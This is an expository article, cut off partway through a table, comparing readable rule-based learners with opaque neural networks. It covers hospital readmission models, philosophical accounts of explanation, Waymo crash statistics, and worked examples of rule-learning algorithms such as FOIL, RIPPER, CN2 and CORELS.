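# Rule-based inductive learning as an alternative to black-box machine learning

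## Two ways for a machine to learn from examples

In machine learning, a program learns from examples how to make predictions, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote for each case. Induction is an older philosophical term for reasoning from observed cases to a general claim or to a prediction about the next case, and in that sense every learning program is inductive. The programs differ in the form of what they learn. Rule-based learning produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this", and some related methods produce formulas or small logical theories. Neural networks store what they learn as numbers, often millions or billions, and people cannot read the reasons for a prediction from those numbers. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much accuracy users lose by requiring a model that people can read.

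### One task, two models

Hospitals want to know which patients are likely to come back within 30 days of going home. The examples are the records of past patients, each labeled with whether the patient came back in that time.

Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, gave a rule learner the records of 7,944 patients from a large US hospital. Each record had 33 columns, with entries such as "chronic pain" or "feels unsafe". The program returned an ordered list with the riskiest patients at the top. It begins like this:

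- If the patient has bed sores and has missed appointments, the risk of readmission is 33%.
- Otherwise, if the patient has a poor prognosis and needs maximum care, the risk is 28%.
- Otherwise, if the patient is in poor condition and has missed appointments, the risk is 25%.

("Poor condition" means frailty, malnutrition or signs of neglect, and "maximum care" means the patient cannot leave bed.) Five more rules follow, and a last line gives everyone else a risk of 0.9%. To use the list, a nurse starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. The first three rules cover 1,385 patients, about one in six, and going by the list's percentages, they account for more than half of the readmissions. A nurse who suspects that missed appointments reflect a lack of transport more than poor health can see where the list uses them, and can object.

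A neural network for the same table would instead consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. All the units in a layer work on the same inputs. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the risk. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The program computes a risk for each patient in a batch, compares these risks with what happened to the patients, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time with another batch.

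Training a neural network produces a table of weights. Even a small network with 33 inputs, one layer of 20 units and a single output has 701 numbers, counting one constant per unit. No single number represents "bed sores are dangerous", because the bed-sores input feeds all 20 units and its effect on the predicted risk depends on the other 32 inputs.

Networks in actual use are far larger. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one called NYUTron, with 109 million adjustable numbers, for the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. Its input is the doctor's discharge note, so nobody has to choose columns in advance. The researchers first hid random words in 7.25 million clinical notes and trained the network to fill the gaps (pretraining). They then trained it further on notes labelled with whether the patient came back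 (fine-tuning). In a small trial on 20 cases, NYUTron flagged nine of the eleven patients who returned, while the median of six physicians flagged half of them at the same rate of false alarms. Twenty cases are too few to settle much, but the result shows why a hospital might want such a network. However, a doctor who wants to know why NYUTron flagged a particular patient would have to work it out from 109 million numbers.

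Wang and Rudin's list is an explicable model because a person can read, follow and criticise the model itself, without needing a second model to explain it. NYUTron is a black box, or opaque model, because its computation is too large and complex for a person to follow, even with full access to it. Opacity is different from secrecy, since a company can keep a simple rule list secret, and publishing every weight of NYUTron would not make it any easier to follow.

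A model written in rules can still be hard to explain. In *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026), an AI agent works through 14,000 intensive-care stays and accumulates 3,085 rules about the risk of death and readmission. A doctor could quickly check any one of these rules, but probably no one could follow how all 3,085 bear on a particular patient.

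### Training data, test data and overfitting

The percentages in the readmission list describe the same patients the program learned from, so they are a poor guide to how well the list will do on new patients. A program could write one rule for each of the 7,944 patients, matching that patient's entries in all 33 columns. Those rules would be nearly flawless on the original patients but close to useless on anyone new. This is overfitting: the model fits accidental patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases as a result. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the usual warning that a model with too many adjustable numbers can overfit and so look more accurate than it is. This can happen with a network that has millions of weights or with a very long rule list.

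The remedy is to withhold some examples (the test data) while the program learns, then score the finished model on them. When examples are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. Wang and Rudin split their records into five parts, learned a list from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test data once.

Wang and Rudin measured accuracy by the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rule list scored 0.80. NYUTron also scores about 0.80 on readmission, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different patients in different hospitals, and one group may be harder to predict. On the same patients as the rule list, a random forest, an opaque model that combines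 the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.79, and logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per column, scored 0.82.

A test set can also mislead if it resembles the training data more than real use will. When Jiang and colleagues tested NYUTron, it scored 0.84 on notes from the same years as its training notes and 0.80 on notes from a later period. The later notes are closer to real use, since a deployed model is used only on patients who arrive after its training. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the training data and those a model is used on, affects both rule lists and networks.

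### Where the dispute came from

Rule learning began as a way to reduce the labour of building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules. In the 1970s, programmers got these rules by interviewing the specialist. A day of one person's work typically yielded a few rules, while a complex task could need hundreds or thousands. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called this the bottleneck. Part of the difficulty was that experts hold much of their knowledge tacitly and often struggle to make it explicit, as Bloomfield notes in a case study of Expert-Ease, a rule-induction program. But experts could usually look at a case and give a verdict, so researchers wrote programs that induced rules from cases and their verdicts.

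Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted to judge such programs on two scales, how well they predict and how well people can understand what they have learned. In 1988 he set out three grades. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its result to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the training data. NYUTron is a weak learner in this sense, however accurate it is. The readmission list has the symbolic form that the strong grade requires. To qualify as ultra-strong, it would need a trial in which doctors who had read the list made better predictions than doctors who had spent their time on the 7,944 records. Such trials are expensive, whereas anyone with a test set can measure accuracy, and by the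 1990s the standard definitions of machine learning no longer included Michie's second scale.

Philosophers took an interest in rule learners for a different reason. Francis Bacon, in the seventeenth century, wanted a method for deriving laws from observations more or less mechanically. Karl Popper, in the twentieth, thought there was no such method. In his view, scientists guess and then try to refute their guesses, and logic cannot explain where the guesses come from. Gillies (1996), in *Artificial intelligence and scientific method*, used learning programs to support Bacon's side. He argued that scientists had used Bacon's kind of induction very rarely or never, a reading of the history that Giza's *Maszyny a metoda naukowa* summarises and largely accepts. Gillies thought machine learning had changed that. His evidence, according to Williamson (2004), in *A Dynamic Interaction Between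 Machine Learning and the Philosophy of Science*, was the success of GOLEM, a program that had learned a scientific hypothesis from data.

Popper's followers were not persuaded. In *Machine Guessing*, Miller answers that whatever a program produces is still a guess, or else the output of a procedure that somebody guessed would suit the task. Miller adds that learning machines may be impressive engineering without showing anything about how induction could be justified. More recently, Andrews (2025) objected in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no learning program is free of theory, because it needs concepts before it can infer anything.

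The readmission list supports much of both objections. People chose the 33 columns, limited each rule to two conditions and set the program to expect about eight rules. Within those limits, the program made a random change to the list at each of 5,000 steps, swapping, replacing, adding or removing a rule. It always kept a change that improved the list's score, and kept a harmful one only with some probability. That looks more like Popper's conjectures and refutations than like Bacon's ascent from observation to law. Still, no person made those guesses, so Gillies is right to that extent. Giza grants that the induction in such programs includes some of Popper's rejecting of hypotheses, but doubts whether the low-level statistical rules they find deserve to be called scientific laws. Gillies returned to the subject with a co-author who works in machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and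 Philosophy of Science from the 1990s to 2020* (Gillies and Gillies, 2020) considers how the conclusions of 1996 need to change given the much more powerful programs that came later. A hospital has no reason to trust a rule just because a mechanical procedure drew it from data, and still needs to check it on the test patients.

Meanwhile, the choice between readable and unreadable models had become a practical one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a US project of the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule learner on the same project had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals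 had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Sending such patients home because of this pattern could have killed some of them. The neural networks had presumably learned it too. The team could have corrected for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

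Statistics and computer science were moving the other way. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman urged statisticians to judge models by how well they predict, and wrote that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction. In 2012 a deep neural network (one with many layers) won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Such networks came to dominate image and speech recognition, and then language processing. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, co-author of the readmission list, called for interpretable models in place of black boxes wherever the stakes are high. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she denies that the conflict holds in general, but accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language.

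### Two separate questions

Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. The advice is based on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that the most accurate model will usually be one nobody can read, and that people can understand it afterwards.

Whether explainable systems can be as accurate as opaque ones is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a table of patient records and a chest X-ray.

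A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that is produced after training, either by a separate method or by the model itself. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and a rationalisation if it gives a plausible reason that did not produce it. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish the two, because a model can be right about nearly every patient while the reasons given for its predictions are invented.

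Whether rule lists can predict as well as other models and whether a model like NYUTron can be explained faithfully are separate questions. Even if rule lists predict readmission from tables as well as anything else does, a hospital that turns to something like NYUTron to use its doctors' notes still needs to know whether the explanation beside each warning is faithful. If someone finds a way to explain NYUTron faithfully, a list of eight rules might still predict just as well, and the hospital would not need the explanation. If the explanations turn out to be rationalisations, that does not make rule lists any more accurate, and the hospital then has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for reasons it can check.

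## Deciding what counts as an explanation

A doctor who asks why NYUTron flagged a patient could get very different kinds of answer: all 109 million of the model's weights together with the discharge note, a phrase such as "several falls this year", or a medical account of why similar patients tend to be readmitted. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about which answers count as explanations. They have proposed different standards, so an answer can meet one and fail another.

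### Laws, causes and usefulness

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim opened the modern discussion in 1948. On their account, explaining an event means deducing a description of it from premises that include at least one law of nature. Suppose a steel ball bearing starts to roll across a flat table. The law is that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, and the particular condition is that somebody has just put a magnet near the bearing. The movement follows from the two together. The general pattern is:

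- laws: L1, L2, …, Ln
- conditions: C1, C2, …, Cn
- therefore: E (the event)

Every premise must be true, E must follow from the premises by logic alone, and the deduction must fail without the laws. Hempel later added a version for laws that hold only with a certain probability. For instance, someone might explain a patient's breast cancer by citing her mutated BRCA1 gene and the high rate of breast cancer among women with that mutation.

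The deductive account accepts some arguments that don't explain anything. If a magician casts a spell on some salt, it can be validly deduced that the salt will dissolve in water, from the true premise that all salt under such a spell does. Yet the spell has nothing to do with the dissolving. Causal accounts exclude cases like this. Wesley Salmon held in 1984 that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of physical processes and the points where they meet and alter one another. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because they emit a second sound wave, the inverse of the first, and the two interfere. In mechanistic accounts, which became prominent around 2000, an explanation describes the parts of a system and what each part does, with no gaps. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist describes how messenger RNA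 binds to a ribosome and moves through it, and how the ribosome releases the protein. In James Woodward's causal account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. The spell therefore doesn't explain why the salt dissolves, because the salt would have dissolved just as well without it.

Bas van Fraassen asks for much less. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. A physicist who uses electrons to predict the tracks in a cloud chamber need only believe that the tracks will match the prediction, and can stay neutral on whether electrons exist. On this view, explaining is one use people make of a theory. An explanation answers somebody's why-question, and a good answer depends on the contrast the person has in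 mind. "Why did this patient come back?" can mean why this patient and not the one in the next bed, or why within a month and not after a year. Some researchers appeal to this view to defend simple rules that only imitate a network. But empirical adequacy is stricter than a good test score, because it covers every observable case, including those nobody has seen yet.

### Whether the weights explain the output

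Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks already have explanations in the classical senses. Their example is a network that grades breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. It has 18 layers, was trained on 41,479 images, and agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of test images when both used a four-grade scale. An explanation of one of its grades in Hempel's sense lists every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable grade. The grade then follows by arithmetic. A statistical explanation would cite the training procedure and the training images to account for the network's accuracy. A causal explanation traces the signals from node to node, and a mechanistic one describes the nodes and layers as parts and signalling as their activity.

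This argument applies to networks of any size. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when somebody replaces the law with a longer list of laws that together entail it. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation, so any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

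In *Axe the X in XAI*, Andrés Páez rejects almost all of this. (XAI is "explainable AI", the field that develops methods for explaining opaque models.) He points out that Hempel required laws to be general and expressly excluded statements that amount to a finite list of particular facts. The weights of a trained network are such a list, and they describe only that network. The statistical explanation accounts for the network's reliability, but the question was why it gave this output. The nodes only pass numbers to one another, and numbers are not physical processes, so this is not causation. Causation happens in the computer's circuits, where nobody can match the electrical events to the steps of the calculation. Páez adds that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, since many different settings of the weights would perform equally well.

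That last objection is weak, because the owner of this network can still open the file and read its weights even though equivalent networks exist. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this situation, in which anyone with access can inspect every operation without learning what the operations mean. Páez's point about laws is better, but it matters less than he suggests. Whatever we call the deduction, it describes exactly what produced the verdict, and a radiologist cannot use it.

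Philosophers who follow van Fraassen's pragmatic account would say that something useless to its audience is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not yet understand, as students often do. This disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", and Páez proposes asking instead whether people understand the system. He would judge that by what they can do, such as correctly working out how the output would change if an input changed. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can test it.

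Zerilli thinks an explanation need not follow the computation when its purpose is to judge whether a decision was justified. Suppose a city council bans tall buildings. A developer who wants to object would find the two or three considerations that swayed the majority much more useful than scans of every councillor's brain before the vote, even though the scans would be more complete. Zerilli asks that an explanation be brief and that it let people predict the system's decisions, including those on new cases, at least as well as officials' stated reasons let people predict officials' decisions. He would describe a parole network as if it held beliefs, for example that an offence above 8 on a ten-point scale by someone over 21 means high risk. He accepts that engineers need more than this to repair a system, and that even a full account may not settle what to make of a correlation that nobody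 understands.

Zerilli raises the hardest case for his own view. A risk model may use criminal record and age but not race, and still produce scores that race predicts well. He considers an explanation that cites race somewhat misleading but valuable. It would help expose a discriminatory pattern. But a prisoner who challenged the use of race would be objecting to an input the model does not use. And if the link between race and criminal record weakened, the explanation would stop predicting the scores even though the model had not changed.

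### Knowledge how and knowledge with a rationale

A deduction from a network's weights explains why the network graded an image as dense, but not whether the tissue is dense or why. Gillies (2024) addresses these questions in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* by asking what kind of knowledge a deep network provides.

He starts with Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who in the 1940s distinguished knowing how from knowing that. A witty person knows how to make good jokes but cannot state the rules for making them. The specialists whose rules programmers tried to write down in the 1970s had the same difficulty. Claims to know how are usually easy to check. If a ten-year-old says she can play chess, you can find out by playing a game with her, without asking the reasons for her moves.

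Other claims do need reasons, and Gillies calls these knowledge with a rationale. His main example comes from Leibniz. The Greeks, the Romans and every other people known to the ancients saw that day and night always follow one another within 24 hours. An enormous number of observations supported this law, with no exceptions. The law was still false, because on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, the winter sun stays below the horizon for weeks. More data from the Mediterranean would never have revealed the mistake, but Newton's mechanics and the theory of the Earth's rotation did. An astronomer can use them to derive a corrected law, which makes an exception for regions near the poles at certain times of year. Observations of tides, pendulums and projectiles confirm Newton's theory, which gives the corrected law indirect support that the old one lacked. In machine learning terms, the ancient law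 had a perfect score on all the available test data but failed under distribution shift, and the theory identifies where it will fail before anyone collects data there.

A second example shows that more data can make a correlation more certain without making it causal. When a barometer falls, rain is likely, but pushing the needle down by hand will not make it rain. Gillies updates the example with millions of smartphones that have a barometer app and a rain sensor. A company that collected all their readings would have overwhelming evidence of the correlation, but a hacker who lowered every reading would not make it rain. Gillies is arguing against Chris Anderson, who wrote in 2008 that with enough data "correlation supersedes causation".

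Researchers can build a rationale for a correlation by adding evidence of other kinds. In a study of seven countries that began in 1958, Ancel Keys found a correlation of 0.84 between the share of calories that people got from saturated fat and their deaths from coronary heart disease. Japanese participants ate little of this fat and had few such deaths, but their genes might have protected them. Keys therefore looked at Japanese emigrants who had taken up an American diet, and found that their rate of heart disease was about the same as that of other Americans. Rabbit experiments and human autopsies then suggested a mechanism, in which saturated fat raises cholesterol and cholesterol helps to block arteries. A randomised trial also found fewer cases of arterial disease on a diet low in saturated fat. Nutrition researchers still dispute how strong the case is.

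Gillies concludes that deep networks provide knowledge how. They recognise images, translate and play Go, which people also do without being able to say how. In general, the networks do not provide knowledge with a rationale, because that requires connecting a result to known theories and causes, which nobody can do if the result is unreadable. He allows for some exceptions, because methods for explaining networks may improve and knowledge of the training data helps a little. Opaque networks therefore suit tasks where a demonstrated skill is enough, but not decisions for which somebody is owed reasons. In his example, a hiring network that learned from past appointments could reproduce old biases of race and sex, and an employer sued for discrimination would have no reasons to offer the court.

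A readable model does not necessarily have a rationale. By Gillies's definition, nothing learned purely from examples has one. Habaraduwa (2024) makes this point about decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests, in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*. A tree gives a cut-off for each variable, but no reason why the variable matters. People can look for a rationale for a readable rule, though they may not find one. The rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients was readable, but like a barometer, it predicted an outcome without explaining it. Doctors who could read the rule also knew how hospitals treated asthmatics, so they could see what was wrong.

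### Sullivan's reply: the evidence is what counts

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan denies that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. She begins with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who laid out two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. After enough moves the board was segregated. This showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but it took years before researchers found some limited evidence that they had done so in any actual city. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models "link uncertainty", and Schelling's model had plenty of it even though it was completely transparent.

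She then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records, and does so more accurately than competing models. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not separate the sick from the healthy. The network, in other words, was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
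- Another network identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole indicates cancer, so the link is strong, at least for white skin, which dominated the training images.
- The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each person it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers offered this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, yet many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for profile pictures.

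Of the three models, only the melanoma network does much to help people understand its subject. All three are equally opaque, so Sullivan infers that the difference comes from something other than opacity.

The comparison establishes that the link matters, but it is less convincing as a case against transparency. The third network's makers found its problem by examining which features it responded to, so they had to see partly inside it before anyone could judge the link. The melanoma network relies on what dermatologists already knew. If it had picked up a new sign of cancer, somebody would have to extract that sign before a clinic could test it.

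Gillies treats link uncertainty as the same thing as low empirical confirmation. He agrees that people can reduce it by choosing training data carefully, as the makers of Deep Patient did when they decided not to predict HIV because behaviour plays so large a part in it. But he thinks this usually does less than theory can do for a readable model. The training data for large language models are so vast and mixed that people may learn very little from them. Sullivan has since given transparency a larger role, holding in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a model needs both stronger outside validation and more transparency when its errors would be more harmful. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's account and treats learned models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without deriving them from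 deeper theory.

### Buckner's reply: people are opaque too

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, thinks critics hold neural networks to a standard that people do not meet. Experiments suggest that we often make up plausible reasons for our actions afterwards, even though we believe we can look inward and see why we acted. Buckner argues that this belief confuses two demands that an account can satisfy separately, one for the causes of a decision and one for grounds that show it was correct.

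Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them is a poor way to find out whether it is faithful to what caused a decision. In one study, researchers recorded what people said while playing the video game Frogger, then trained a program to attach similar remarks to the moves of a network playing the same game. Observers preferred these remarks to a bare announcement of each move and to the network's own confidence figures, although the figures were probably the closest of the three to what had caused the move.

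Gillies agrees with Buckner about skills, but answers that a judge has to give both a verdict and a rationale clear enough for an appeal court to examine. Buckner could respond that the written reasons may not be what moved the judge. That is true, but an appeal court can still check whether the law and the evidence support the verdict, and for this purpose the judge's psychology hardly matters. In a discrimination case, the psychology of the person who made the decision matters a great deal, because the court wants to know whether race or sex affected it, and excellent grounds composed afterwards would conceal the answer. So some reasons can be checked on their merits, whoever or whatever supplied them, but others are useful only if they describe what actually led to the decision.

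### What a safety record can replace

Gillies also predicted in 2024 that "self-driving cars are unlikely to become a reality", because networks make mistakes that no person would make and there may be no time to catch them on the road. A translator, by contrast, will catch a bizarre error in a text. Changing a few pixels can make a network mistake an elephant for a car, and a few Post-it notes can make it miss a stop sign.

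By 2026 the evidence was against him. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's own figure of 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The comparison is not straightforward, because crash data for driverless cars are harder to sort through than data for human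 drivers, as *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) points out. But the gap is large, and both sets of figures show fewer crashes for Waymo.

The cars may well still make strange errors, but these have been too rare or too mild to outweigh the ordinary human errors that the cars avoid. Gillies's own test for knowledge how, which is to watch whether someone can do the task, would have been a better guide for him than his worry about opacity. A city deciding whether to admit such taxis can rely on their crash record without inspecting the model's weights, provided its streets resemble those where the cars built up the record.

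That proviso is Leibniz's point about the Arctic. Totals can hide local differences, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to Austin as an exception. The cars' record may also not cover snow, unfamiliar roads or a major software update. Nor can it rule out very rare failures. If some kind of failure has never happened in 271 million miles, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a rate of up to one per 90 million miles. Because the cars share their software, one flaw could affect many of them on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

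Crash rates also don't explain a particular crash. An investigator who has to assign blame, or an engineer who has to prevent a repeat, needs to know what caused it. Many decisions also leave no record comparable to crash rates. When a hiring program rejects a good applicant, for example, nobody finds out how well she would have done the job.

### Four questions to ask of any explanation

No single account covers all of these cases, but together the accounts provide four questions for the rest of the comparison between readable and opaque models.

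1. Does the account describe what produced the output? This is the test of faithfulness. The full list of a network's weights passes it, and an explanation that cites race fails it if the model never used race. A rule list passes automatically, because the list is the model.

2. Is it true of the world? The asthma rule described its model exactly and was still dangerously wrong about asthma. Answering this question takes evidence from outside the model, such as a known mechanism, a trial or data from another place.

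3. Does it show what would change the output? A nurse can see from the readmission list that removing "missed appointments" from a patient's record may lower the predicted risk. Whether arranging transport would keep that patient out of hospital is a different matter, and belongs under the second question.

4. Can the person who needs it use it? Patients, doctors, engineers and judges need different things, and only a trial with the people concerned can show whether they got them. Eleven million weights may be just what an engineer needs to rerun a faulty calculation, but they are no help to the patient.

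## Learning rules from a table of examples

Learning a rule list means finding a good one among an enormous number of possible lists. Wang and Rudin's program searched by making random changes to a list, but most rule learners are more systematic. The older ones build a model one condition at a time and rarely revise a choice. Some newer ones can prove that no better model of the same kind exists, though the proof may take hours. All of them start from tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure.

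### Growing one rule at a time

The basic method for learning a rule list is sequential covering. The program starts with an empty rule, which covers every case, and adds conditions until the rule covers mostly cases of one kind. It then trims the rule using cases it held back, removes the cases the rule covers, and learns another rule from the rest. When it can find no more worthwhile rules, it adds a default prediction for all remaining cases.

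Take 100 patients, of whom 40 came back to hospital within 30 days (the positive cases) and 60 did not (the negative cases). Suppose the program has two good candidates for its first condition:

- A, "has missed appointments", fits 27 positive and 3 negative cases.
- B, "is over 75", fits 35 positive and 15 negative cases.

B catches more of the patients who came back, but A is right more often. One way to weigh these against each other comes from FOIL, a program that Quinlan (1990) presented in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. FOIL learns logical rules about relations, but its formula works just as well on an ordinary table:

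gain = p1 × [log2(p1/(p1 + n1)) − log2(p0/(p0 + n0))]

Here p0 and n0 are the numbers of positive and negative cases before the program adds the condition, and p1 and n1 are the numbers that still fit afterwards. The part in brackets is a saving in bits. If 40% of a group came back, it takes 1.32 bits to say that a given patient is one of them. If 90% came back, it takes only 0.15. The formula multiplies this saving by the number of positive cases that the condition keeps:

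- A: 27 × [log2(0.9) − log2(0.4)] = 27 × 1.1699 ≈ 31.6
- B: 35 × [log2(0.7) − log2(0.4)] = 35 × 0.8074 ≈ 28.3

The program therefore chooses A, even though B catches eight more of the returning patients.

One program, RIPPER, which Cohen (1995) introduced in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, uses two thirds of the cases to grow a rule and the other third to prune it. Suppose the 100 patients are the growing set and 50 others are the pruning set. RIPPER keeps adding conditions until the rule fits no negative cases in the growing set. Adding "lives alone" might exclude the last three negative cases, but also seven positive ones. RIPPER then scores each version of the rule on the pruning set with (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative cases it fits. If "missed appointments" alone fits 12 positive and 2 negative cases there, it scores 0.71. If the longer rule fits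 7 and 2, it scores 0.56, and RIPPER deletes "lives alone".

Cohen arrived at this score after finding a flaw in an earlier program, IREP. IREP's score effectively depended only on p − n, so it preferred a rule that fits 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases to one that fits 1,000 positive cases and 1 negative, although the second rule is almost never wrong. On one artificial problem, IREP's error stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000.

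After settling on "missed appointments", the program removes the 30 patients it covers. Of the 70 who remain, 13 came back. Suppose "has bed sores" fits 10 of these and 2 of the others. The list is now:

- If the patient has missed appointments, predict a return.
- Otherwise, if the patient has bed sores, predict a return.
- Otherwise, predict no return.

IREP stopped adding rules at the first one that was wrong on more than half of the pruning cases it covered, which could end learning too early. A rule that is right three times in four but covers only four pruning cases has about a 5% chance of failing this test by bad luck. In a series of ten such rules, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. RIPPER instead counts the bits needed to write down the rules plus their exceptions, and stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far. It then revisits each rule, growing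 one replacement from scratch and another by extending the existing rule, and keeps whichever of the three gives the smallest total.

RIPPER is also fast. In Cohen's test on an artificial problem with 500,000 noisy examples, it needed 61 minutes of computing. C4.5rules, the main rival at the time, would have needed about 79 years, judging by its times on smaller samples.

*The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) describes an older program, CN2, that guards against hasty choices differently. It keeps several promising partial rules at once and extends all of them, a technique known as beam search. A condition that is second best by itself can therefore still be part of the best rule when combined with another. CN2 ranks rules by entropy, which measures how mixed the cases are. Entropy is 0 if all the cases have the same outcome and 1 if two outcomes are equally common. A has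 an entropy of 0.47 and B of 0.88, so CN2 also ranks A higher.

But a condition that fits a single positive case has an entropy of 0, so it would rank above both. CN2 therefore also tests whether a rule's result could be due to chance, by comparing the cases it covers with a random selection. Thirty patients picked at random from the 100 would include about 12 who came back, whereas A covers 27 who did. The test statistic for A is 33, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. The statistic for the single-case rule is 1.8, so CN2 rejects it.

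### Decision trees

A decision-tree algorithm also starts by choosing one test, but it keeps both groups that the test produces. It then splits each group with another test, and repeats this until the groups are nearly pure or too small to split. Each end point, or leaf, gives a prediction. Every path from the top to a leaf is a rule, and exactly one path fits each patient. That gives trees an advantage over lists, because the meaning of a rule in a list depends on all the rules before it, as Clark and Niblett point out.

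The classic programs are Quinlan's ID3, its successor C4.5, and CART, by Breiman and colleagues. ID3 picks the test that most reduces the average entropy of the groups. The entropy of the 100 patients is 0.97. Splitting on A leaves an average of 0.63, and splitting on B leaves 0.68, so ID3 would put A at the top. CART usually measures impurity with the Gini index instead, which also ranks A above B here. For a numerical column, such programs sort the values and try cut points between neighbouring ones.

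These programs are greedy, meaning that they take the best immediate step and never reconsider it. This fails when two columns matter only in combination. Suppose patients come back if they have weak kidneys and get a high dose, or have healthy kidneys and get a low one. If all four combinations of dose and kidney function are equally common, half the patients on each dose come back, so splitting on dose gains nothing. Neither does splitting on kidney function. A column with a slight accidental link to the outcome, such as the day of admission, will look better than either, even though a tree that tests dose and then kidney function would make no mistakes.

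*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any depth there are data on which a greedy tree does barely better than a coin toss, while a method that looks further ahead is almost always right. In practice the loss is usually small. Studies cited in the paper report an average accuracy gap of one or two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps of up to ten points on some datasets.

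Optimal and greedy trees differ more consistently in size than in accuracy. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real datasets. With enough data and no limit on depth, greedy trees could match or beat the accuracy of optimal ones, but they remained larger. With a depth limit, greedy trees remained less accurate even when given more data. Optimal trees also overfit less than greedy ones, provided that the user tuned the tree's maximum size on held-out data. Some researchers had feared the opposite, because optimal trees fit the training data as closely as possible.

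### Proving that no better list exists

A greedy program cannot tell its user how much better another model might have been. CORELS can, for rule lists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It gives each list a score, and lower is better:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The user sets λ, the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding. The default prediction costs nothing. For the 100 patients, the scores are:

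| List | Misclassified patients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No rules: predict no return for everyone | 40 | 0.40 |
| Missed appointments | 3 wrongly flagged + 13 missed = 16 | 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 |
| Missed appointments, then bed sores | 5 wrongly flagged + 3 missed = 8 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |
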